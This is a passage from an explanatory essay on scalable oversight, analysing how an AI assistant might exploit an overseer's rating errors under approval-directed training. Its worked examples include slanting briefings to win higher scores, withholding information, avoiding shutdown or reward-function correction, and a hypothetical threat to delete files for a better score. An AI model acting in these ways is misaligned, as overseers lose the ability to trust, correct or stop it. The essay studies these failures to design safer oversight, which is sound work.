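Correlation among the overseer's errors does not always help her. Suppose one of the four acts in each of the ten situations is slanted. A slanted act is worth −1, but she doesn't notice the slant and rates it +1, while she correctly rates every other act 0. The best-rated policy slants in all ten situations. She expects it to earn 10 points, but it loses 10, so her rating is 20 points too high. That exaggeration is larger than when all her errors were independent, and it is the same whether she rates acts or policies. An agent that knows about this blind spot doesn't need a wide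 search to exploit it.

As with decoupled approval, an error that raises every rating equally is harmless. An optimistic mood, for example, doesn't change which policy wins.

### Asking for an explanation

An overseer who might misunderstand a proposal can ask the agent to explain it, but this gives the agent another chance to win her over, as it does with single acts.

Even an explanation that isn't designed to persuade can make a judge less careful. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images, varying only the explanation that accompanied each answer.

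| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, but on average they worked no better than a plain justification. Judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had already called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation came with them, against 10% when the explanation was empty filler. Warning the judges, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became better at rejecting wrong answers.

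On average the judges accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones, with no clear change in how well they told the two apart. If an overseer approves every policy she rates above a fixed mark, explanations will lead her to approve more bad ones. If she ranks policies that all come with equally good explanations, much of the increase in her ratings should cancel out, as with the optimistic mood. An agent that writes all the explanations could still put more effort into explaining the policy it prefers.

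Longer arguments can also have more influence. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), AI evaluators conceded more often to rebuttals that contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. But they kept their correct answers more often than their wrong ones, so their own knowledge gave them some protection. An overseer judging an unfamiliar policy may have less protection.

Training could worsen this problem if the agent's explanations earn it approval. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tested language models using the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which the earlier example of the prosecutor and the judge illustrated. Frontier models persuaded well in these tests, and reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

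It might be better to reward explanations that the overseer can use. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* suggests rewarding an AI when a simulated human understands its explanation well enough to rerun the experiments behind it. An unfamiliar concept is either nonsense, which the human should reject, or built from other concepts that may be easier to grasp. For a policy, one could ask the overseer to predict what the agent will do in situations that someone else has picked. If the proposal hid the fact that the agent slants its briefings, she would wrongly predict a plain one. This tests whether she knows what the policy does, though she might still misjudge its consequences.

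### Help from other AI systems

A second AI system could read the assistant's proposal and point out that it omits the exaggeration. In debate, the best-known version of this idea, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. After a debate between two copies of the model, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they still chose the false statement about 42% of the time. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). An overseer who hears about a policy only from the agent proposing it is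 in a similar position to the people with one adviser.

Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. In tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Replacing a human overseer with an AI judge could therefore remove the benefit of debate.

Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues mention earlier work in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to game the judge. However, selecting more persuasive arguments made little difference to the judge's final accuracy in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), where each debater could draft up to four arguments per round and submit the one that the opposing model found most persuasive. But choosing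 among four drafts is a very small search, and probably puts much less pressure on the judge than training does.

The overseer could instead average the ratings of several AI judges. Arbuzov works out how much this helps if k judges rate N equally good options and the best average wins. The winner's rating is too high by

m_N · √( σ_β² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] + σ_ε²/k )

where m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, σ_ε is the size of the random noise in each rating, and σ_β is the size of each judge's lasting bias for or against particular options. The correlation ρ measures how far the judges share these biases. As k grows, everything under the root shrinks towards zero except σ_β²ρ, the part they share.

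In his example there are 20 options, with σ_β = 0.5 and σ_ε = 1. One judge exaggerates the winner's rating by 2.09. Ten judges with unrelated biases reduce this to 0.66, but ten whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges can't bring it below 0.89. AI judges trained on similar data might well share a preference for dramatic briefings, so adding more of them would do little to expose the slanted policy.

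The judges can agree and still be wrong, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates the slanted policy by 6 points, their scores are the same as if the policy were 6 points better. Finding the error requires an outside measure of quality, such as cases with known answers. The overseer may have such cases for past work, but seldom for a policy that nobody has carried out.

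### Limiting the search

Another remedy is for the agent to consider fewer policies. Suppose that, of the 1,048,576 policies, 1,000 are good and one is a trick that the overseer would rate above all the others. If the agent compares every policy, it will choose the trick. If it compares 5,000 chosen at random, the sample will contain about five good policies on average and have only a 0.5% chance of including the trick. The agent could also go through the policies in random order and stop at the first one the overseer finds acceptable. If she would accept only the good policies and the trick, the agent would reach the trick before any good policy about once in 1,001 tries.

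These odds depend on the policies being selected at random. An agent that can predict her ratings might search a million policies privately and show her only three. Each would already have been selected for its appeal to her, so the limit has to apply to how the agent generates proposals. Christiano's proposal includes a related condition on the overseer, Hugh, who should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the options he rates.

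The overseer might also refuse to approve a dangerous search. Demski points out in *Policy Alignment* that a robot following his formula would not use a planning program if the overseer expected the program to exploit loopholes in how she had stated the problem. This protects her only if she knows which programs to distrust, and he concedes that she could easily be mistaken.

### Approving the agent's reasoning

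Christiano's essay also proposes making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed. Before Arthur looks for the wording that would most impress Hugh, he would have to decide to look for it. If Hugh would disapprove of that decision, Arthur would not start the search. Hugh might still rate some actions too highly because he doesn't understand them, but Arthur wouldn't search for them. Christiano's test is whether Arthur gets approval for reasons Hugh approves of, which an agent exploiting Hugh's mistakes would fail.

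Internal approval would mainly stop the agent from deliberately misleading or swaying its overseer, Hugh. It offers less protection when the agent searches without any intent to deceive and happens to find a policy that Hugh overrates. "Compare all the policies and propose the best" sounds sensible, so Hugh might approve of thinking that way without realising how much it would exaggerate the winning policy's rating. A commenter on the essay doubted that internal approval would avoid errors in Hugh's ratings, and thought it would only move them down a level.

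Moving the errors down to individual steps of reasoning could still help if Hugh judges small steps more reliably than complete plans. But he would have to rate a huge number of steps, and someone would have to build an agent whose reasoning divides into steps he can rate. One participant in the discussion replied that internal approval was not really relevant to advanced AI built with roughly present-day methods.

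## Can a judgment made in advance still depend on what the agent does?

Armstrong and colleagues compare two instructions for a new agent. The first is to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, and the second is to maximise the reward that somebody will write there in an hour. The agent can rig the later message by writing it itself, but it can't affect the earlier one, so the first process is uninfluenceable, provided the agent properly obeys the instruction.

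Policy-level approval depends on the overseer's beliefs and values before day 1, which the assistant can't change by the time it acts. But the assistant still has to find out what they were. It can consult her notes, interview her or use a model trained on her past ratings, and it may be able to change all of these sources.

### Evidence about an old judgment

Suppose the assistant knows that the overseer gave the plain policy a 7 before day 1. It doesn't know how she scored the slanted policy, and thinks 2 and 8 equally likely. It expects that if it slants the briefing and asks her on day 2 what score she had given the slanted policy, she will say "8" even if she had given it a 2, because her standards will have dropped. Whether slanting is better than the plain policy for the assistant depends on what it maximises.

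| What the assistant maximises | Plain | Slanted, followed by an interview |
|---|---|---|
| The score she really gave before day 1 | **7** | 5 |
| The score she reports on day 2 | 7 | **8** |
| The estimate of a program that treats interviews as 90% reliable | 7 | **7.4** |

An assistant that cares about the real score learns nothing from an interview whose answer it can predict, so its estimate stays at 5. By the expected-belief result, no way of collecting evidence can raise that estimate on average. The assistant also has a reason to protect the evidence, because shredding her notes would lower its expected score by half a point. If it could read the notes before day 1, it would choose the slanted policy only if she had given that policy an 8, and it would expect 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5.

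The program in the bottom row also estimates her real score, but it gives the interview too much weight and puts a 90% chance on 8 and a 10% chance on 2. An assistant that foresees this mistake and wants a high estimate will slant the briefing. Much current training has this structure, since developers train a model to imitate human raters and then train another system to get high scores from it.

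In *Policy Alignment*, Demski says that his agent goes wrong only if it has a bad estimate of the human's beliefs and values. This is reassuring if the agent is trying to estimate them accurately, but an agent that is trying to get a high estimate may cause the error on purpose. Demski also thinks that human beliefs are probably incoherent, so the agent has more room for error because it has to decide which of them are "real" and which are irrational.

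Armstrong's pair of posts *Reward function learning* (2018) makes a related distinction between a list the agent can only read and one it can also write on. He warns that a read-only list can easily become writable as the agent grows more powerful. He expects that an agent can generally rig any learning process that uses human feedback, including most versions of approval-direction, because its acts affect the feedback. He still thinks a little rigging may be acceptable if the method has other good qualities.

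Separate records are more useful if they all come from one judgment. In *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong imagines a ghost that has an opinion about a robot's career and possesses whichever parent the robot asks. If the robot finds the ghost's diary, it changes its forecast of both parents' answers equally, so it still has no reason to prefer asking one parent over the other. The overseer's earlier judgment could be like the ghost's opinion, with her notes, her emails and the minutes of a meeting all reflecting it. If an assistant altered only the notes, they would also contradict the other records, which someone could notice.

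### Scores she never gave

An overseer can't score a million policies before day 1, so most of her "earlier judgments" are scores she would have given if asked. There may not always be a fact about what those scores would have been.

Armstrong's *Learning values, or defining them?* (2017) compares two questions: whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. The referee in that match allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand. The teapot question has an answer even if nobody ever finds it. Everyone already has the relevant facts about the match, and the answer depends on what "won" means. Armstrong argues that many methods meant to discover human values actually define them.

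The overseer dislikes exaggeration, so she would probably have disliked the slanted policy if someone had described it to her. Her view of two unfamiliar research programmes may depend more on how she is asked. Suppose she would favour the cautious one if an interviewer first asked about embarrassing errors, and the bold one if he first asked about missed opportunities. An assistant that runs the interview can then determine her supposedly earlier judgment by choosing the order of the questions.

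In the discussion of *Reward function learning*, Armstrong says that three things happen when an AI asks someone about her preferences:

- the AI learns about them;
- she learns about them too;
- she forms preferences she didn't have before.

He thinks these can't be cleanly separated. People's preferences are so incomplete that they have to form new ones, but this also gives the AI a way to manipulate them.

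A more optimistic commenter proposed that the AI ask whichever questions it expects to learn most from and keep its estimates consistent with the expected-belief result. The AI could then never expect a series of questions to push its estimate in a chosen direction. Armstrong replied that the problem arises when a person's answer counts as permission and the AI doesn't need the information. The commenter's rule works well when the answer already exists, but if the interview creates the answer, an AI that knows how each order of questions will turn out can still pick the order that leads to the answer it prefers.

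Whether the overseer already has the values needed to judge a policy may depend on how far ahead the policy reaches. A commenter on Armstrong's *Uninfluenceable learning agents* distinguishes narrow values, such as having a nice time now or staying in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious ones about how the universe should be in the long run. He thought it plausible that most narrow values exist at the start, but doubted that people's preferences about the distant future are detailed enough to act on. Another participant objected that these ambitious values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, or she would have no reason to care what she concluded after long reflection. The first commenter answered that caring about the reflection could itself be a narrow value. If the first commenter is right, the overseer's standpoint before day 1 is a firmer basis for judging a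 two-day job than a fifty-year plan.

### Forecasts that come true

A model of the overseer's judgment can also change that judgment if she sees its predictions. Suppose the model predicts whether she would have approved a policy before day 1, then shows her the prediction for confirmation. She agrees 95% of the time when it predicts "approve" and 80% when it predicts "reject". Without seeing a prediction, she would say "reject" 70% of the time. If developers grade the model on how often she confirms its predictions, it scores highest by always predicting "approve".

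LessWrong's reference page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that makes itself more likely to come true by affecting its environment. Unspoken beliefs can do the same, since people who believe they are confident may become more confident. The page lists Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), an informal story about the problem in oracle AI (systems that only answer questions).

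This can happen without any planning by the model. If training strengthens each guess that she confirms, it will strengthen "approve" more reliably than "reject", and the model will drift towards "approve". The developers can prevent this by recording her answer before she sees the guess. The model then scores 70% for "reject" and 30% for "approve", so training favours predicting what she would have said without seeing the guess.

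### The overseer who starts the next round

Training usually runs for many rounds, so influence can build up. Suppose the overseer scores whole policies at the start of every round. An assistant can't gain within a round by influencing her, because she has already given her scores. But what it did in round 1 may affect how she scores policies for round 2.

The overseer scores a mildly slanted policy 6 because she misses part of the slant, but she still prefers the plain policy, which she scores 7. However, the mildly slanted policy makes her more generous, so all her scores in the next round are 3 points higher. Two versions of the assistant each work for their own overseer.

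| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Mildly slanted version | 6 | 9 | 15 |

If the developers choose a version after round 1, they keep the plain one. If they wait until after round 2, they keep the slanted one, whether they compare totals or only the latest scores. Neither version has to look beyond the round it is in for this to happen, because the developers' later choice takes the round 2 scores into account.

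Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this effect in small learning systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it receives, such as a change in its users' tastes. They define an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is hidden if the system wouldn't learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed if it would. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the performance measure stays the same.

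One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next move, so an agent that always defects averages −½, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic agent should defect. Cooperation is the warning sign because it means the agent is investing in its future situation when its designers wanted it to ignore the future. Slanting a briefing to get an easier overseer in the next round would be the same kind of investment.

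Agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method, with no weight on future rewards, almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the weakest fifth with copies of learners from the strongest fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each learner was still myopic. Cooperation was more likely with larger populations, because they contained more unusual learners for selection to favour, and with shorter intervals, because selection happened more often.

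Cooperation appeared even when selection followed every move, so a longer horizon can't fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suspected that selection was also responding to a correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to be in the row of the table with higher rewards.

A test of this used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each act's reward. The agent gave no weight to future rewards, and there was no selection between learners. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The table shows how this can happen. After a stretch of cooperation, an occasional defection earns ½, so defecting begins to look better. But once the agent switches to defecting, it earns −½ for every defection after the first. Its estimate of the reward for defecting soon falls, and it goes back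 to cooperating.

An agent that gives no weight to the future can still learn from rewards that its own earlier behavior made possible, which weakens the case for relying on myopia alone. An assistant that changes slowly during training is in this position, because its overseer has already spent many rounds with a policy much like its current one.

#### Swapping overseers

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that gives up reward now to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the briefing example, the two versions of the assistant would trade overseers after round 1. The plain version would get the more generous overseer and score 10 in round 2, while the slanted one would score 6, so the plain version would win 17 to 12 in total.

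In most tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its level under ordinary training, but with ten learners and selection after every move, it still reached as much as 20%.

It did not work well in a simulated news service, where a system predicted which articles readers would click. Showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and people who liked what they saw used the service more. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further and the readership change faster. The extra drift appeared only with learners that were right more than 60% of the time. With weaker learners, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

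All these systems were tiny, and Krueger and colleagues deliberately built worlds in which influence was possible, so the experiments show that selection can reveal an incentive that a single learner does not respond to, but not how often this happens when companies train large models. Swapping human overseers is also of limited use if nearly every version of the assistant slants its briefings, because every overseer it could move to has already become more generous.

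#### Keeping one standpoint for every round

The developers could instead use the overseer's standpoint before round 1 to score policies in all later rounds. The mildly slanted version would then score 6 every time, whatever its effect on her. But by round 20 they would be scoring policies with beliefs she no longer holds. They would have to reconstruct those beliefs from records, and the policies might involve things she had never considered before round 1. If they update the standpoint every round, her scores reflect what she has learned, but also any influence the assistant has had on her.

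Carroll and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Every definition either risked encouraging undesirable influence or was too cautious. They took this as a sign that there may be no straightforward solution.

### An overseer who has predicted the agent

An agent's conduct can also be related to an earlier judgment if the overseer predicted that conduct. Philosophers study this kind of relation through Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

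In evidential decision theory, the value of an act is the payoff the agent should expect on learning that it has chosen that act. Taking only the closed box is therefore worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. In causal decision theory, only the effects of the act count. Since the agent can no longer change what is in the closed box, taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

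Oesterheld adds his overseer, who scores the agent's choice by expected value, to this problem. After act a and observation o, an evidential overseer gives the score

E[ U | a, o ]

and a causal overseer gives

E[ U | do(a), o ]

where U is the value of the outcome, and do(a) means that something outside the situation sets the act to a. The agent can also reason in either way when it predicts her score. Which way of reasoning determines the choice depends on what she sees.

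In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who sees how much money the agent receives scores that amount, whether she reasons causally or evidentially. A causal agent then takes both boxes, and an evidential agent takes only the closed one. If the overseer sees only the agent's choice, she has to estimate the amount. An evidential overseer gives a score of 900,000 for taking the closed box alone and 101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent then takes only the closed box, because its choice causes her score. A causal overseer scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking the closed box alone, so even an evidential agent takes both.

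| Agent's reasoning | Overseer's reasoning | Choice if she sees the money | Choice if she sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Both boxes | Closed box alone |
| Evidential | Causal | Closed box alone | Both boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | Closed box alone | Closed box alone |

The agent's decision theory therefore determines its choice if the overseer judges by the state of the world, while the overseer's decision theory determines it if she judges by the act alone. Once she has seen the outcome, her estimate is the same whether she conditions on a or on do(a). By the expected-belief result, the score the agent expects from her then equals its own expectation of U.

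A causal overseer who sees only the act must either score it inaccurately or encourage a choice she considers irrational. Once the agent has taken both boxes, she agrees that it has probably got only $1,000. But if she scores the act on that basis, she rewards taking one box.

Oesterheld concludes that people who want the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent's choices should have her assign scores before she learns anything new about the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. Policy-level approval is consistent with this advice, and in his model the agent's single decision can be the choice of a whole policy. He leaves open whether the results extend to a sequence of decisions, and which decision theory, if any, describes modern reinforcement learning.

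### When the choice is evidence about the score

Oesterheld does not discuss manipulation, but one of his assumptions matters for it. In his proof for the case where the overseer sees only the act, he assumes that her private information about how to score is independent of what the agent does. This assumption fails if she has predicted the agent's behavior and the prediction affects her scores.

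Suppose that before day 1 the overseer reads samples of the assistant's past work and predicts whether it will follow the plain policy or the mildly slanted one. She is right 90% of the time. If she expects slanted briefings, she assumes the job is hard and gives every policy 3 extra points. She writes down a score for each policy and seals the sheet in an envelope.

| | She expected the plain policy | She expected the slanted policy |
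|---|---|---|
| Score for the plain policy | 7 | 10 |
| Score for the mildly slanted policy | 6 | 9 |

The plain policy scores one point more in both columns, so a causal assistant chooses it. An evidential assistant reasons that if it slants, she probably expected it to and has been generous. It expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7 from slanting and 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 from the plain policy, so it slants. With these scores, an evidential assistant slants whenever her predictions are right more than two-thirds of the time.

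Let b be the frame of mind in which she filled in the sheet, and R(π, b) the score she gave policy π in that frame of mind. The causal assistant maximises

Σ P(b) · R(π, b)

and the evidential one maximises

Σ P(b | π) · R(π, b)

An error that raises every score equally was harmless when the agent only compared policies. Here it favours slanting, even though slanting can't change what is in the envelope, because the assistant treats its choice as a sign of how large the error was. It is doubtful whether this counts as manipulation, since the assistant doesn't cause the overseer's generosity, but its briefings will still mislead her on day 1.

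The assistant could instead open the envelope and follow the policy with the highest score on the sheet. The plain policy has the highest score in both columns, so the assistant wouldn't need to consider what its choice implies about the overseer. Alternatively, she could score the policies before she learns anything about this assistant. Her scores then wouldn't depend on its character, but they also wouldn't reflect what she could have learned about its skill and reliability.

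A learning system might behave like the evidential assistant without any theory of decision. The Q-learning agents that Krueger and colleagues tested sometimes acted as if their present cooperation were evidence that they had cooperated before, which is evidential reasoning about their own past. These experiments don't settle the separate question of whether large models would treat their choices as evidence of how someone had already judged them.

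### Threats she can foresee

A policy can also contain a threat, such as "if the overseer scores this policy below 8, delete the project's files". An overseer who thinks the policy is worth 2 can safely give it a 2 if the assistant won't follow a policy that scores low, because then it won't carry out the threat either. But if the assistant will carry out the threat whether or not she approves the policy, it will delete the files if she gives it a 2. She may then give it an 8 even though she still thinks it is worth 2. This is coercion rather than manipulation, and judging in advance doesn't prevent it, because she is responding to what she expects the assistant to do.

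Oesterheld's overseer can't be threatened in this way because she always scores by the value she expects from the outcome, without considering the effects of her score. The formula for V₀(π) offers the same protection, but only if the overseer keeps using it under pressure.

Suppose instead that she writes a single score in the envelope: 7 if she expects the plain policy and 8 if she expects the threat. Her prediction is again right 90% of the time. An evidential assistant expects 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.9 if it threatens and 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1 if it follows the plain policy, so it threatens. A causal assistant that chooses after she has sealed the envelope gains nothing from the threat.

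She can change this by committing in advance to write 2 whenever she foresees a threat. Threatening is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5 to the evidential assistant, and the plain policy is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5. The commitment works because the assistant takes her likely response into account. If the assistant would threaten her whatever she did, she would only lose the files by committing.

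In *Policy Alignment*, Demski describes a bargain that could tempt an AI that judges policies by a very broad prior of its own. Such a prior might give some alien world a higher probability than ours. Powerful beings there could offer to serve human values in their world if the AI served alien values on Earth, and the AI might accept. An AI that used the human's prior would accept only if humans would approve of the bargain. How well it resisted such offers, and threats, would therefore depend on how well the overseer had thought about them before she fixed her standpoint.

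## Does the agent still gain by steering the later overseer when her decisions matter?

Under policy-level approval, a higher rating on day 2 is worth nothing to the agent in itself. But the policy may still define success by the later overseer's rating, have the agent ask for her opinion, or let her stop a plan that is under way. Steering her affects the policy's score differently in each case.

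### Her rating as the standard

The earlier overseer may expect to know better on day 2, and so approve the policy "do whatever I will rate most highly once I have seen it". U₀ is then her later rating, so the agent again gains by steering her. The same work earns 9 after the slanted briefing and 4 after the plain one. Foreseeing the slant doesn't protect her, because the slanted briefing is an improvement by the standard she has adopted.

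Carroll and colleagues call a similar objective "final reward". It is appealing because people usually refine what they want over time, so their judgment in hindsight ought to be the best.

### Her opinion as evidence

Suppose instead that the assistant can build one of two designs, which are equally likely to suit her better. The right one is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. She approves the policy of asking her on day 2 which to build. After a plain briefing she picks the right design 80% of the time, and after a slanted one 50%. The policy scores 8 with the plain briefing and 5 with the slanted one, so in this case distorting her opinion lowers the score.

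*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that treat a user's feedback as evidence of a fixed goal. The only reason such an agent can have to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. Even that can go wrong, since the agent might interrogate the user forcefully to learn more. The result assumes that the feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions.

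An assistant that shares its overseer's goals may still hide things from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a human and an assistant who want the same outcome but each see only part of the world. An act interferes with the human's observations if another act with the same effects would have given her more information.

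Suppose the assistant knows that a supplier is about to fail. It can't message the overseer, but it can withhold the supplier's price list. If she and the assistant have agreed that a missing list means "don't order", withholding it gives her more information than it takes away. Emmons and colleagues prove that optimal play sometimes requires acts like this, but that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. The overseer might mark the omission down if she rated it alone, but she would see its purpose if she judged the whole policy.

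An overseer's mistakes give the assistant another reason to hide information from her. Suppose design A is better than design B by either 1 point or 9, with equal probability, and she picks the worse design with probability 1/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the gap she sees between them. If she learns the true gap, she errs 27% of the time when it is 1 and almost never when it is 9, for an average loss of 0.14 points. If she knows only that the gap averages 5, she errs 0.7% of the time and loses an average of 0.03 points, so the assistant does better by keeping the details from her. Honest evidence therefore raises a policy's score only if the earlier overseer expects her later self to use it well.

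### Her power to stop the plan

Now suppose the earlier overseer has approved a plan, and the later overseer can stop it after reading a briefing. She stops it 40% of the time if the briefing is plain and 10% of the time if it is slanted. A stopped plan is worth 0.

If the plan is always worth 10, the plain briefing scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the slanted one 0.9 × 10 = 9. The assistant gains by slanting, because this protects the plan from needless stops.

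If the plan is worth −10 in 40% of cases, and with the plain briefing she stops it only in those cases, that briefing still scores 6. With the slanted briefing, she allows the plan in all the good cases and three-quarters of the bad ones, which scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the assistant now gains by informing her honestly.

Slanting makes a difference only in the 30% of cases where it prevents a stop. If the plan is bad in a fraction b of those cases, slanting changes the score by

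0.3 × [10(1 − b) − 10b] = 3 − 6b

The agent therefore gains by slanting if the earlier overseer expects fewer than half of the objections it prevents to be right. If a bad plan would lose 100 instead of 10, the agent gains only if she expects fewer than one in eleven to be right. V₀ uses her probabilities, so the agent's own confidence in the plan matters only as far as she trusted that confidence at the start. If the earlier overseer is very sure of her plan, the agent has a reason to manage her later doubts.

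She may also count steering itself as bad. If she deducts c points for a slanted briefing, the change in score becomes 3 − 6b − c. With c above 3, slanting never raises the score in this example. But a fixed deduction may be too small when the stakes are higher. If the plan were always worth 1,000, preventing those stops would gain 300 points.

#### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a closely related choice. A robot wants what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan immediately, tell her the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can switch it off. Compared with its best alternative, the robot gains the following by waiting:

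Δ = E[ π(U) · U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

Here U is the value of the plan to her, and π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead when it has that value. If she stops exactly the plans that would harm her, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could either help or harm her. In the case above where she stops only bad plans, waiting is worth 6 and going ahead regardless is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so Δ is 4. If the plan is always worth 10, Δ is 6 − 10 = −4.

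The next table adds a case in which she stops plans at random.

| | Plain briefing | Slanted briefing | She can't stop the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is always worth 10 | 6 | 9 | **10** |
| It is bad 40% of the time, and she stops only bad plans | **6** | 3 | 2 |
| It is bad 40% of the time, and she stops plans at random | 1.2 | 1.8 | **2** |

A slanted briefing works like a partly disabled switch, so its score always falls between the other two. If the overseer stops the plan at random, her stops carry no information about it, so the agent does best without them even though the plan often fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

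Even a perfectly rational overseer can stop a good plan if the agent knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to such cases and finds that, in optimal play, an agent helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less, though it never makes the outcome worse on average. So if an earlier overseer expects the assistant to know much more than she will on day 2, she may, by her own standard, favour a policy that works around her later objections.

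As a possible safeguard, Demski suggests in *Policy Alignment* giving the agent a strong bias towards accepting correction, so that it needs a lot of evidence before it concludes that people don't want it to accept correction in a particular case. In the terms used here, the agent would start by assuming a large c.

### Agents that guard their standard

The later overseer might change what the agent is aiming at instead of stopping its plan. Everitt and colleagues study this possibility for agents that use current-reward-function optimisation. Like Demski's observation-utility agent, such an agent judges its plans by its present standard. At step k, it maximises

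Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later step t, and Θₖ and Θₜ are the settings of the reward function at steps k and t. The policy-level formula follows the same principle, with settings that date from before day 1.

An agent of this kind gains nothing by giving itself an easier reward function, but its later self will act on whatever reward function it has by then. If the agent takes this into account, it has a reason to prevent changes to its reward function, even corrections.

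Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. A user will correct the reward function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain tiles.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximises the rewards it will receive | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects both |
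| It uses its present reward function and allows for its later self having another | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| It uses its present reward function and assumes its later self will too | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |

The agent in the bottom row has no reason to seek the correction or resist it, because it plans as if its aims will never change. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the last two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

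When the later overseer can interfere, the policy-level formula puts the assistant in the middle row. V₀ counts everything that follows from a policy, including her stops, so it rewards the assistant for preventing any stop that the earlier overseer would regret. Planning as in the bottom row might not fix this. For that row, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is private to the agent, so changing it alters only the agent's aims. That assumption fails if the later overseer changes her mind and cuts the power, because her opinion then affects the world directly and the assistant has a reason to influence it.

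### Scoring as if she had not been steered

Armstrong and colleagues propose scoring the agent by what people would have said without its influence. In their envelope example, the agent maximises the reward that somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. It could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what that person would have written.

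To apply the idea to any process for learning a reward function, they choose a default policy π, such as doing nothing. In each possible world μ, the probability of a reward function R is then

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h)

where the sum runs over every history h that the default policy could produce in that world. The agent's actual conduct doesn't appear in the formula, so the process is uninfluenceable.

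If the default is "write the plain briefing", the work on day 2 scores 4 whichever briefing the assistant actually writes. The assistant also has a reason to learn what the overseer would have thought after a plain briefing, and the easiest way may be to write one.

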